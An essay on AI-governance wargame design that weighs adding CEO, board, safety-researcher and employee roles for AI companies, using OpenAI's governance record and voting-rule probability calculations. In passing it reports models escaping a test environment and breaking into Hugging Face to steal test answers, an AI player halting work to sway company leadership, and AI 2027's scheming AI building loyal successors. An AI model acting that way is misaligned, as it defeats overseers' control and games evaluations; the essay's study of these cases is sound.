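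The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, draws on tabletop exercises, conversations with experts, direct experience at OpenAI and discussions with policymakers. These are sensible sources for a scenario, but a reader who finds a believable episode of company politics in it cannot tell whether it came from players in an exercise or from a former employee's memory.

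None of the accounts described here reports human players having an employee leak test results to a journalist, a head of safety resign in protest, or a board fire its CEO, although all three are plausible. A simulation by Contrary Research, set in a world inspired by *AI 2027*, comes closest. Five teams privately submit their decisions each round, and an AI system works out the results without dice. The rules give leaking internal safety concerns to the press as a sample action, which means players may try it, but isn't evidence that anyone did or that it worked.

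*Wargames* comes closest to simulating a boardroom coup. In it, AI agents played out the five days of the OpenAI crisis 20 times. Sam Altman, the chief executive whom the board had removed, returned to the company in only 4 runs, and the researchers conclude that the real outcome was unlikely. The simulation took his removal as given, so it can't show when a board would decide to act. The researchers also gave every agent the aim of controlling OpenAI or ending up in the best possible position, so no run could include a board member who cared mainly about safety and would accept losing the job over it. With only 20 runs, the true chance of Altman's return in the simulation could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%.

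The table sorts the main claims by how well play supports them. "Observed" means a facilitator or player reported it happening in a game, and "inferred" means somebody drew a more general conclusion from play.

| Claim | Exercise | How the company was represented | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies stress safety to governments and neglect it internally | Intelligence Rising, four teams | Single actor | Observed often; Gruetzemacher and colleagues rely partly on memory |
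| Teams don't delay the most advanced AI over safety | Intelligence Rising, four teams | Single actor | Observed, with one possible exception; the rules encourage it |
| Disagreement among company players can lead them to refuse a government | Intelligence Rising, four teams | Single actor, shared seat | Observed in some games |
| Heads of research can form their own alliances | Intelligence Rising, eight players | CEO and head of lab | Observed in a few games; Avin and colleagues give no details |
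| Whoever writes the AI's instructions gains power in a company dispute | AI Futures exercise | Unclear | Observed in one session; inferred as a general rule |
| An AI can stop work to influence who runs the company | AI Futures exercise | Unclear, with a separate AI player | Observed in one session |
| One player for the safety community has little influence | AI Futures exercise | No company role | Inferred from weak roles in other games |
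| Real competition will make developers reckless | Intelligence Rising | Single actor | Inferred |
| Staff leak, a safety lead resigns, or a board removes the CEO | None | – | Plausible but unreported |

The last row may partly reflect poor records. Twenty-six games of Intelligence Rising are undocumented and AI Futures players keep names to themselves, so someone may well have resigned in protest during a game without anyone writing about it.

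### Why the two kinds of game are hard to compare

Companies had power struggles in AI Futures sessions, while the reports from Intelligence Rising focus on races and treaties. The extra roles could explain this contrast, but so could several other differences.

One is how much time a turn covers. Early Intelligence Rising turns covered a year or two and AI Futures rounds a few months, and the second of the two sessions above began only about nine months before superintelligence. The OpenAI crisis lasted five days. In a game with two-year turns, a facilitator could summarize it in one sentence of the next world update, and the players would never make a decision about it. In a game with rounds of a month or two, it could take up most of a round, whether or not the board had its own player.

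The players also differ in experience. Many in the early Intelligence Rising games knew little about a lab head's job, whereas those in the session Adler joined drew on experience in fields such as AI and national security, and Adler had worked at OpenAI. Someone who has been through a company's internal disputes will probably start one in a game, and will know which threats are believable. Sentient Futures chose participants for their potential influence on the animal movement and gave them roles that matched their expertise.

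Facilitators have a large effect on both the AI Futures exercise and The Endgame. Someone who had played both wished the games could respond faithfully to players' creative strategies, and felt limited by the facilitators' quick, improvised rulings. A facilitator who finds office politics interesting may let a resignation cause a scandal, where another would mention it and move on. The AI Futures Project offers to run its exercise for people and also invites them to run it themselves, so sessions under the same name can have quite different rulings. Organisers also rewrite the material. Sentient Futures ran the AI Futures exercise once unchanged, ran it again with a new scenario about animals, and then modified it further.

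The scenario alone can reverse a result. One player compared two AI Futures sessions whose main planned difference was which government took the danger seriously, and the humans won one and lost the other. If the designer had also added a safety lead to the session the humans won, they could easily have credited the safety lead with the win. To find out what the safety lead contributed, a designer would have to keep everything else the same, which nobody running these exercises appears to have tried.

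The closest like-for-like comparison is between the two versions of Intelligence Rising, because much the same people designed and ran both. In the eight-player version, which had a CEO and a head of research at each company, players in almost all games kept pursuing more advanced technologies as hard as their resources allowed, even after earlier advances had proved risky or destabilising. In the four-team version, no team held back its most advanced AI for safety. Giving each company a second role therefore made no obvious difference to the race.

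Even this comparison is weak, because the designers changed other rules between the versions. The two reports also aren't independent, since three of the four people who wrote the later paper had written the earlier one. The choice of roles matters more, because a head of research has little reason to want less research, and nobody in the eight-player game had the job of asking for less.

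## What can a CEO, a board, a safety team and employees do, and how can rules express it?

A player whose job is to ask for less also needs a way to get it. A role card that reads "you worry about safety" gives the player only an opinion. To write a better card, a designer must find out what the company's rules let the person in that role do (formal power), what that person can do anyway because others need or fear them (informal power), and what they know at the time of the decision.

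Most of the documented cases come from OpenAI, which publishes its procedure for launching models and has had unusually public quarrels. Other developers may work differently.

### The chief executive

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the company's policy for testing whether a model could cause severe harm and deciding what to do if it could. In the April 2025 version, "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the CEO or a person the CEO designates, makes every final decision. That person decides whether a model launches, accepts any remaining risk, appoints the internal group that gives safety advice, and decides how much money and staff the safeguards get. They also approve changes to the policy, including rules that apply to the CEO.

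The policy also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable ones, provided that this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, that OpenAI publicly admits the change, and that its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's. The CEO of the company that distrusts its finished model while a rival prepares a similar one could let the rival release first and then invoke this clause. A game designer can give the CEO's player this option, with the same conditions.

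A CEO's informal power comes partly from access to people nobody else in the company can easily reach. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters he had talked with White House officials about the need to slow AI development as models grow more powerful, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The CEO also knows what investors expect and what rivals seem to be planning. But the CEO tends to learn about the model itself second-hand, from a recommendation with a report attached.

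There was a clear example of a CEO stopping work that same month. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Altman said the incident forced the company to pause its model training. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that OpenAI also shut down and encrypted the more capable of the two models, an internal prototype.

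It isn't clear whether Altman chose to pause or had to. Several outside experts thought the episode might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's own policy, at which the company has pledged to stop development until it has better controls. OpenAI has not confirmed that it did. In a game these are different rules. One gives the CEO a brake, and the other pulls the brake whatever the CEO wants. The first is easier to defend from what OpenAI has said, and a card for it might read:

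> You decide whether to launch, and you may stop any project immediately. You may launch against your safety advisers' recommendation. The facilitator records each time you do, and the board can ask to see the record.

### The board

On paper, the board is the only group in a company that can remove the CEO. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. A nonprofit controlled the company, and its board had six members, including Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. The other four voted Altman out and took the chairmanship away from Brockman. In public they said only that Altman had not been consistently candid with them.

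The four directors had the votes to dismiss Altman but little other power. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered him a job and said it would hire OpenAI's staff too. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated him. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal. Within five days Altman had agreed to return, and only one of the four, Adam D'Angelo, kept a seat on the board.

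Later testimony and reporting have mostly added detail about what the directors knew and how they learned it. Helen Toner, one of the four, said on a TED podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In October 2025, Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct, and that much of its evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. He said he had considered the removal for at least a year, waiting until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly to Altman, and had not expected the staff to feel strongly about it.

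These accounts come from people who took sides in the dispute. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Safety plays a larger part in Toner's account. The directors removed the chief executive, and the participants still give different reasons for it, so a designer would be wrong to treat November 2023 as a case of a board stopping a dangerous model.

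The board got its information because two executives who worked under Altman decided to share it. In a game, if the players who hold those jobs stay quiet, a board player has no particular reason to use the power to dismiss the CEO.

OpenAI has since changed how its board oversees safety. In May 2024 the board formed a safety and security committee whose leaders included Altman and whose members included four department heads, CIO Dive reported. Later that year the committee became independent of management under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Altman was no longer a member. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, company leadership briefs the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. Under the April 2025 framework, the committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse a launch decision or order a different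 course. The board can therefore now intervene without dismissing the CEO, but by default it still gets its information from the people it supervises.

> You may demand any report, reverse a launch or dismiss the CEO, each by majority vote. You begin with the CEO's summary. If you dismiss the CEO, you must name a successor, and the staff and investors each get one action before the round ends.

Most of the lesson of that card is in its last sentence. Without that sentence, a dismissal would always succeed, and OpenAI's November 2023 leadership crisis would have ended on its first day.

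### The safety team

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders, reviews the evidence on each launch that the framework covers. The group can find the safeguards good enough and recommend the launch, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and recommend stronger ones or a different kind of release. It has to keep its recommendations as targeted and "non-disruptive" as it can.

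Leadership then decides, and it can do so without the group's participation. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", meaning that it can't block a launch by never finishing its review. Leadership appoints members for one year, may reappoint them, and picks the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. The group is therefore guaranteed a role in the process but can't control the outcome. The company's more recent *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, keeps this arrangement. OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risk acceptable, "as informed by" the recommendations of the group and outside experts.

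Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the published policies of 12 developers for *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found that most don't specify who has the final decision or a veto. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. Anthropic, at 75%, was the only company to describe such a post in detail. A wargame designer who gives a fictional company's safety lead a veto therefore can't justify it by common practice.

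Safety staff run the tests, so they see a problem before anyone else, and they often know people outside the company who would understand what they found. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine it. Jasmine Wang had co-led the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

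OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, and said the work required a high degree of trust, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It has not published the specifics, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the break-in.

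The researchers give a different account, and each reports a different reason for the firing. Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email. In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that Wang had received this access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it did not. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. Balesni, who had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning readable to human monitors, believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to the letter, Balesni did this work in discussion with board members and senior executives,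 and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

All three deny leaking to the press a story about a technique that makes models harder to monitor, and they say the story hurt their own work.

The two accounts can't both be complete, but they could both be partly true. A company may find a real breach of its rules and also be glad to lose the people who committed it. Without the specifics, outsiders can't tell whether that happened, so a designer who wrote "the CEO punishes safety staff for speaking up" into a scenario would be taking the researchers' side. It would be better for the rules to preserve the uncertainty by letting the CEO's player dismiss someone and announce any reason, or none, and leaving the other players to decide whether they believe it.

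The three also kept pressing the company after they lost their jobs. They addressed their letter to the board's safety committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council, published it, and asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors. A player whose character loses their job can do the same and stay in the game.

One complication is easy to miss when writing the card. Korbak says he got the news in a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety. "Safety team" covers a manager who answers to the CEO and may have to dismiss people, and also researchers who have the test results but no authority and little protection. One card can't honestly be both. This one is for the researcher:

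> You see the full test results first. You may recommend for or against a launch, or ask for more tests. The CEO may ignore you or decide before you finish. You may talk to outside evaluators. The CEO may dismiss you for any stated reason, and you then keep playing from outside with what you know.

### The employees

Ordinary staff have almost no formal power over a launch. At OpenAI they can request a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, subject to limits on very sensitive information, and they can report suspected breaches of the policy. But according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote in a 2024 open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risks.

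Employees also may not know that there is anything to object to. In the first part of *AI 2027*, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a fictional company's safety team finds that its new model might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection if it escaped. Most employees don't know the model's full abilities. The only people who do are the immediate team, the leadership, the security staff, a few dozen American officials and the Chinese spies who have been in the company for years.

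Employees' informal power comes from their ability to leave, and it matters when they would leave together. The best evidence is from OpenAI in November 2023, when more than nine in ten employees signed a letter threatening to quit. They were making one demand of one company, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. They also supported the CEO, and staff have not tested the same threat against a CEO.

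In the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They argued that every company is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed within a day. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) made that day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Almost a quarter of the signatories, 267 people, withheld their names.

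But company leaders supported the letter. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and its head of safety. Both companies endorsed it, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The letter did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause, with a third party to support it, rather than a pause itself.

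The signatories were a small share of each company's staff. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces an estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Korbak and colleagues later put the number of OpenAI signatories at 394, which would be just under 4%. The other 96% did not necessarily disagree, since many had probably not seen the letter or didn't want their name on it. thezvi also notes that the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people.

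A designer therefore has two cases to work from. When nine in ten employees threatened to leave, they got their chief executive back within days. When one in 25 signed a polite request with management's approval, the company issued a supportive statement. The designer has to guess where between these a staff protest starts to change a company's decision, and should tell players so.

> You represent several thousand employees who agree on little. You know about your own project and the rumours. You may publish a letter, signed or anonymous, or threaten to leave, or both. For the threat to work, you must persuade the facilitator that a large share of the staff would leave and has somewhere to go.

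### A committee vote in AI 2027

Once several players have powers, the game needs a decision rule to settle what the company does when they disagree. *AI 2027* shows how much can depend on that rule. Late in the scenario, the company's researchers collect suggestive but inconclusive evidence that its most advanced AI is working against them, while a Chinese rival is only a couple of months behind. When somebody leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, the government responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders to manage the project jointly. The White House considers replacing the CEO but backs off after employees protest, much as OpenAI's directors had to in 2023.

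The scenario then branches on the committee's vote to keep using the AI or to slow down and investigate. If the committee votes to continue, the AI builds successors loyal to itself, and humanity is wiped out. If it votes to slow down, the researchers rebuild the AI in a form they can check, and people keep control, although a very small group ends up with most of the power.

Nearly everything before the vote, including the company, the evidence and the rival, is the same in both versions. The committee votes one way in the first ending and the other way in the second because the writers needed both outcomes. That's legitimate in a story meant to compare two futures. In a wargame, the players would cast the votes, and the designer would have to decide beforehand who sits on the committee and how many votes a decision takes.

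Suppose that a committee of ten votes on whether the company continues or slows down, and that six members want to continue and four want to slow down. The company continues if a simple majority is enough, but slows down if continuing takes seven votes. The designer's choice of threshold therefore decides the ending, even though the members' opinions are the same. The ordinary employees who found and leaked the evidence have no vote under either rule.

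### The same four opinions under five rules

The effect is easy to calculate for a single company. Suppose a model is ready to launch and each role has a fixed chance of wanting a pause. The invented values are 0.2 for the CEO, 0.5 for the board, 0.9 for the safety lead and 0.6 for the employees. If the four decide independently, the chances can be multiplied.

If the CEO decides alone, a pause happens 20% of the time. The safety lead's 0.9 makes no difference.

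Suppose at least three of the four must agree on a pause. The chance that all four want it is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.054. The chance that only the CEO is against it is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.216. The same calculation gives 0.054 for only the board being against it, 0.006 for only the safety lead and 0.036 for only the employees. The total chance of a pause is 0.366, or about 37%.

If any one of them can stop the launch, it goes ahead only when nobody wants a pause. The chance of that is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.016, so the company pauses about 98% of the time. Everyone's opinions are the same in all three cases, so the company goes from launching four times in five to almost never launching only because the rule changed.

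The default outcome matters nearly as much as the number of votes required. If a pause needs three of the four votes, the model is paused 37% of the time. If a launch needs three, the model is paused 80% of the time. The difference comes from two-two ties, which happen 43% of the time and lead to a launch under the first rule and a pause under the second. A rules sheet that says "three of four must agree" without saying what they must agree to leaves the most common result undecided.

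OpenAI's written arrangement is a fifth possibility, in which the CEO decides and the board can reverse a launch. If the board always learns about the problem and always acts on its opinion, a pause happens 60% of the time. If the board learns about the problem only half the time, a pause happens 40% of the time. Under this rule, whether the board is informed matters as much as anyone's opinion, which is a good reason to let the safety lead's player contact the board.

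Independence is the weakest assumption, because people in one company read the same reports. Suppose instead that the tests look alarming half the time and reassuring the other half. The CEO wants a pause with probability 0.4 after alarming tests and never after reassuring ones. The probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 for the board, 1 and 0.8 for the safety lead, and 0.9 and 0.3 for the employees. Everybody's average is the same as before. The table compares this with the original case, and with a case where the four are independent again but the CEO is twice as likely to want a pause.

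| Rule | Independent opinions | Opinions that follow the tests | Independent, CEO at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO decides | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Three of four must agree to pause | 37% | 45% | 46% |
| CEO decides, and an informed board can reverse a launch | 60% | 52% | 70% |
| Three of four must agree to launch | 80% | 65% | 84% |
| Any one can stop the launch | 98% | 94% | 99% |

The rules rank in the same order in every column, but they differ in how much persuasion affects the outcome. Under the first rule, winning over the CEO doubles the chance of a pause, so players will spend the round talking to the CEO. Under the last rule, it adds only about half a percentage point, so players have little reason to talk to anyone. That may be a fair picture of a company with a strict veto, but it makes the game dull.

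A dispute can continue after a vote. In November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors were enough under the formal rule to remove the CEO, but a different coalition reversed their decision within a week. To represent this, a game needs at least a decision step and then a step in which the losers can respond.

### What would justify each rule

The evidence is strongest for letting the CEO decide, at least for OpenAI, because the company has put this in writing. The text doesn't show how often the CEO overrules the advisers. If leadership has followed every recommendation, the advisers effectively have a veto, and a game would be more accurate if it gave them one instead of following the document. OpenAI keeps records of the advisers' decisions and reasoning, so former insiders could probably settle the question. SaferAI's researchers caution that a company's documented commitments may not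 reflect what it does. Breaking them could at least lead to a fine, because a Californian law allows up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own published framework, though what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

The board's power to reverse a launch also rests on a document. Showing that it works in practice would take a case in which a board learned of a danger against management's wishes and stopped the product. The OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman in November 2023 was not such a case. Until there is one, a designer could reasonably let the board reverse a launch only after another player has brought it evidence of the danger.

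Neither of the three-of-four rules comes from a company's published procedure, and no developer is known to give its employees a vote. Such a rule could be defended only as a stand-in for bargaining, on the grounds that a company rarely holds out for long against most of the groups it depends on. The 2023 reversal fits that argument, since the staff, the investors and the CEO all opposed the board. But it is one episode, and it gives little evidence of how a tie would be resolved. Defending the rule would require a collection of such disputes, preferably including some from other industries, and a count of how often the larger coalition won.

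Some other industries let any one person stop the work. On Toyota's assembly lines, for example, a worker who sees a fault can pull a cord that halts production. To claim that an AI developer works this way, a designer would need to show that employees have a written right to stop a launch and that people have used it and kept their jobs. None of the three researchers dismissed in October 2026 claims to have blocked anything, but they argue that the way they were removed has made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They have an interest in that being true, so an anonymous survey of the staff who stayed would be better evidence. If the survey supported their claim, employees might not use a formal right to stop a launch even if they had one.

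The opinions need evidence as well as the rules. The July letter can't be the source of the employees' 0.6, because its signers weren't asked about pausing a particular model. For the CEO, some evidence comes from Intelligence Rising, where facilitators offered a delay in almost all of the 43 games and no company team took it. If a team wanted to wait one time in five, the chance that every team would refuse would be well under one in a thousand. So 0.2 may be too high for a CEO with a rival close behind. But that game punished waiting, and the chief executive of OpenAI paused training in the summer of 2026, after his company's models had broken into somebody else's computers.

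## What does each added role cost the exercise?

Giving a CEO, a board, a safety researcher and the employees a role card each turns one company into four actors. Every new actor has to talk to the others, make decisions and get rulings from the facilitator. In an exercise of three or four hours, this leaves less time for everything else.

### Talking time

A group of n actors contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who can talk to each other. An exercise with two governments and two companies has 4 actors and 6 pairs. If the designer splits each company into four roles, there are 10 actors and 45 pairs.

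If a useful conversation takes three minutes, each actor needs 9 minutes to speak to everyone else in a four-actor game and 27 minutes in a ten-actor game. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes 30-minute rounds, which would leave each of the ten actors three minutes to make a decision and hear what happened, even if nobody had to wait for a conversation to finish.

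A designer can split less, or limit who talks to whom:

| Design | Actors | Pairs | Minutes each actor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two governments, two single-actor labs | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Both labs split into CEO and safety lead | 6 | 15 | 15 |
| One lab split into four roles, the other whole | 7 | 21 | 18 |
| Both labs split into four, but only CEOs deal with outsiders | 10 | 18 | 18 for a CEO, 9 for the rest |
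| Both labs split into four, no limits | 10 | 45 | 27 |

Letting only the CEOs deal with outsiders makes the exercise easier to run, but it removes some of the best reasons for dividing a lab among several players. Heads of research at rival companies couldn't form an alliance, as they seem to have done in the eight-player game that Avin and colleagues ran, and a safety researcher couldn't call an outside evaluator.

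The pair count overstates how much conversation each added role requires when a company's members get along, since one staff meeting of four people replaces six private conversations. The count is more accurate when colleagues distrust each other, which is usually the situation a designer wants to study by splitting a lab into several roles.

Many sessions of Intelligence Rising already have enough players to fill the ten roles, so splitting a lab doesn't have to mean inviting more people. But the players would lose their teammates. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that arguments between teammates in the same room often led to more creative actions, which were hard to reproduce over video.

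### Enough to do

The player in each added role also needs decisions to make. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in free-form Intelligence Rising, actors with neither research capacity nor direct authority over research barely affected the game and had very few actions available. The designers say this power imbalance is why four teams can produce relatively plausible stories about a problem involving far more people.

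The Endgame had the same trouble with the European Union, which it dropped, and with "The Public", whose players attempted a coup. In *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, the game designer who watched this blames the game's structure, which gave every faction three players, the same kinds of action and the same amount of time. A public doesn't act like a company, so the designer suggests giving "The Public" to a large group of spectators who could vote in elections, or to individual leaders of labour and human rights movements. The designer would probably leave TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, to the facilitators. TSMC is vital to the industry, but its player would want only to build chips, perhaps expand abroad, and avoid being destroyed by China.

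Among the groups inside a developer, a CEO easily passes the Intelligence Rising test. A head of research passes if the rules let that player assign researchers. A board formally passes because it can reverse a launch or dismiss the CEO, but real boards do neither in most months, so the player may have nothing to decide for several rounds.

A safety researcher who can only make recommendations fails this test, while one who can delay a launch or who controls a share of the company's computing power passes. But the test may be too harsh on the first researcher, who might see the results of the company's own tests before its CEO does. The other roles that Avin and colleagues tried included academics, advocacy groups, think tanks and the United Nations, none of which normally would. A player who knows something that the board and the government would want to know is worth including even without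 any authority. Nobody seems to have tried the test on such a player.

A player representing employees has real power only while the company needs them. In the animal-welfare game adapted from the AI Futures exercise, animal advocates organised a strike by vegan employees at a major AI company. The strike worked only briefly, because once the company had AGI it could replace the strikers, and the US government ordered it to fire them. This was one session, and the advocates started the strike rather than the employees, but employees would lose their power in the same way in any scenario where AI takes over research. A designer could then let their player join the AI's side, since *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* proposes that the AI's players begin more or less as spectators and gain abilities as the models improve.

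### Dividing the work instead of the opinions

The same proposal has a simpler way to keep everyone busy, which is to give each company a CEO, a chief technology officer and a chief operating officer with fixed jobs. If only the operating officer negotiates with other companies, four companies still form just 6 pairs of negotiators. The three colleagues can settle their own business in one short meeting, and nobody needs a secret briefing.

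The jobs only work if each officer has something to control, so the proposal adds five resources (chip fabrication, infrastructure, computing power, talent and capital) that players have to learn and facilitators have to track. D. Scott Phoenix had kept The Endgame light because he needed to teach it very quickly. The game designer lists "scope creep" among the biggest worries about the successor.

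Fixed jobs can also bias the players. If the company pauses training, the technology officer has nothing to do. That player then has a reason to oppose a pause, whatever a real technology officer would think of the risk. A designer who uses this scheme should give the technology officer work that continues during a pause, such as testing the existing model or improving its safeguards.

### The facilitator's rulings

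In Intelligence Rising, four teams take two policy actions each, so the facilitator has eight actions to resolve every turn, plus four decisions about where researchers work. Ten actors with two actions each would produce 20. If each ruling took a minute, those 20 would fill two-thirds of a half-hour round.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues found it challenging to rule on actions in real time even with four teams, because players could try almost anything and the subject ranges from technical research to relations between great powers. In online games, facilitators struggled to follow the overall story across many parallel video chats and private messages. Splitting a lab into several roles creates the same difficulty in person, when colleagues leave the room to talk.

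More staff don't necessarily make rulings quick. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, describes a military course in which a team of teachers ruled on students' moves with help from a language model. One teacher briefed the students on the main results immediately, but the rest needed another 30 to 60 minutes to deliver a detailed report. The students' written plans usually ran five to ten pages, so a ruling on a leaked memo should take far less time. Even so, AI wargames often have one facilitator, and players of the AI Futures exercise and The Endgame have complained about hurried rulings.

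Ten actors would hardly slow down an AI adjudicator like the one Contrary Research uses, but someone would still have to judge whether its rulings made sense.

Another option is to keep the limit of two actions per company and make the four roles bargain over them. The facilitator's workload stays at 8 actions, and the players get a realistic reason to argue. But in most rounds at least two of the four will get no action of their own, which brings back the problem of players with nothing to do.

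Some roles save the facilitator work. If someone plays the board, the facilitator no longer has to decide whether the directors believe a leaked memo. In the megagame *Watch the Skies!*, one player runs the global news network and writes hourly bulletins from interviews with the others, so the players produce much of the news. A board member with little to do in a round could do that job, as long as the bulletins used only what the other players chose to tell the press.

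### Secrets between colleagues

Players in a single-actor lab all know the same things. If the four roles in a split lab do too, much of the effort of adding them is wasted, because the safety researcher has nothing to reveal and the board has nothing to find out. So the designer has to write private information for each role, and someone has to brief the players separately. Avin and colleagues sometimes spent 15 to 30 minutes per player. At that rate, ten roles would take two and a half to five hours to prepare, possibly longer than the exercise.

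Secrecy also changes how people behave. In most games of Intelligence Rising, Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw teams use underhand tactics in private while publicly condemning other teams for the same thing. Players who could act secretly inside a company would probably treat colleagues as they treat foreign rivals. Real colleagues also keep secrets, but they eat lunch together and expect to be working together next year.

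Intelligence Rising has an optional rule that would make a quick substitute for private briefings. After players sign a treaty, the facilitator secretly asks each party whether it will comply. In the few games that reached an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, usually at least one party defected. In a game set inside a company, the facilitator could likewise ask each colleague in private whether they will carry out a decision the CEO has announced, which would take about a minute. The question itself would probably lead some players to disobey, because it reminds them that they can.

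Separate players can also act as one. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that people playing the Chinese government and a Chinese technology company often spent most of their turns at the same table planning together, although the facilitators had presented them as separate teams and never told them to combine. A CEO and a safety lead who like each other could easily do the same, and the exercise would then have two players filling what is effectively one role.

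### Goals that start fights

Designers can keep roles distinct by giving each its own goal. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* considers whether to do this for whole factions. One option is to publish specific winning conditions for each faction, with everybody else losing if the AI wins. Players would then cooperate to hold back the AI while looking for chances to sabotage each other. The other option is to set no winning conditions and see what happens, which seemed to the designer more scientific but less satisfying to play.

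The choice matters more inside a company, because assigned goals could create the conflict the designer hopes to observe. Suppose the CEO wins if the model launches this quarter and the safety lead wins if it doesn't. The two will fight over the launch in every session, and an observer will learn only that the players followed their instructions. The simulation of the OpenAI crisis in *Wargames* has this weakness, since every AI agent was given a self-interested goal. The AI Futures exercise leans the other way. According to the listing by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, participants are asked to act as their role realistically would, given what it knows and stands to gain.

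Even without scored goals, players tend to do too much. Writers in War on the Rocks, a magazine about defence and foreign policy, warn that wargames give players "a strong bias toward action that runs contrary to reality". This distorts the board's role most. A real director might hear a summary, ask two questions and approve the launch, then do much the same at the next ten meetings. Someone who has set aside an afternoon to play a director is unlikely to be satisfied with that, and the most dramatic power on the role card is dismissing the CEO. If boards in split games often fire the CEO, player boredom will be a serious rival explanation.

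A better card gives each role a goal of its own and one it shares with its colleagues. The safety lead might want more time for testing but also want the company to stay ahead of a less careful rival. The board's card could list a year with no reason to intervene as a good outcome.

### Finding people who can play the parts

Avin and colleagues found that some players were unsure what a technology CEO does. Those players would probably know no more about a director on a safety committee. The facilitator can explain the basics, but a longer explanation delays the start.

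Experience helps players only up to a point. In at least 10 of the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed, more than half the participants worked in AI development or governance. Players became more confident in their roles over the four years, but the facilitators doubted that confident players were more accurate. Even Americans had trouble switching from a president of one party to a president of the other when an election changed the government partway through a game. Players who find that hard may also struggle to switch between a safety lead and an investor-minded director, so a designer who is short of people shouldn't ask one player to cover both.

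More roles also give players more to choose between. In the eight-player game, Avin and colleagues saw players overwhelmed by the number of technologies they could pursue. Some chose at random, others quickly picked something good enough, and others fixed on one distant goal. If players already choose research projects this way, letting them also write an open letter, appeal to the board or call a journalist may only make their choices more arbitrary.

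### What drops out of the game

A four-hour session that spends an hour on the introduction and debrief has time for six 30-minute rounds. If splitting the labs lengthens each round to 45 minutes, there is time for four. In an AI Futures session, where a round covers one to three months, this shortens the story from 6–18 months to 4–12. In Intelligence Rising, where a turn covers two years and the United States holds an election every second turn, it shortens the story from twelve years to eight and reduces the number of elections from three to two.

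The rounds lost to added roles come from the end of the game, where most of the danger is. Players of Intelligence Rising tended to worry about privacy, disinformation and bias in the first couple of turns, and only later about catastrophe. The struggle over the most advanced AI also happens in the last turns. A facilitator could compensate by starting the scenario later, but the players would then face a crisis they had no part in creating.

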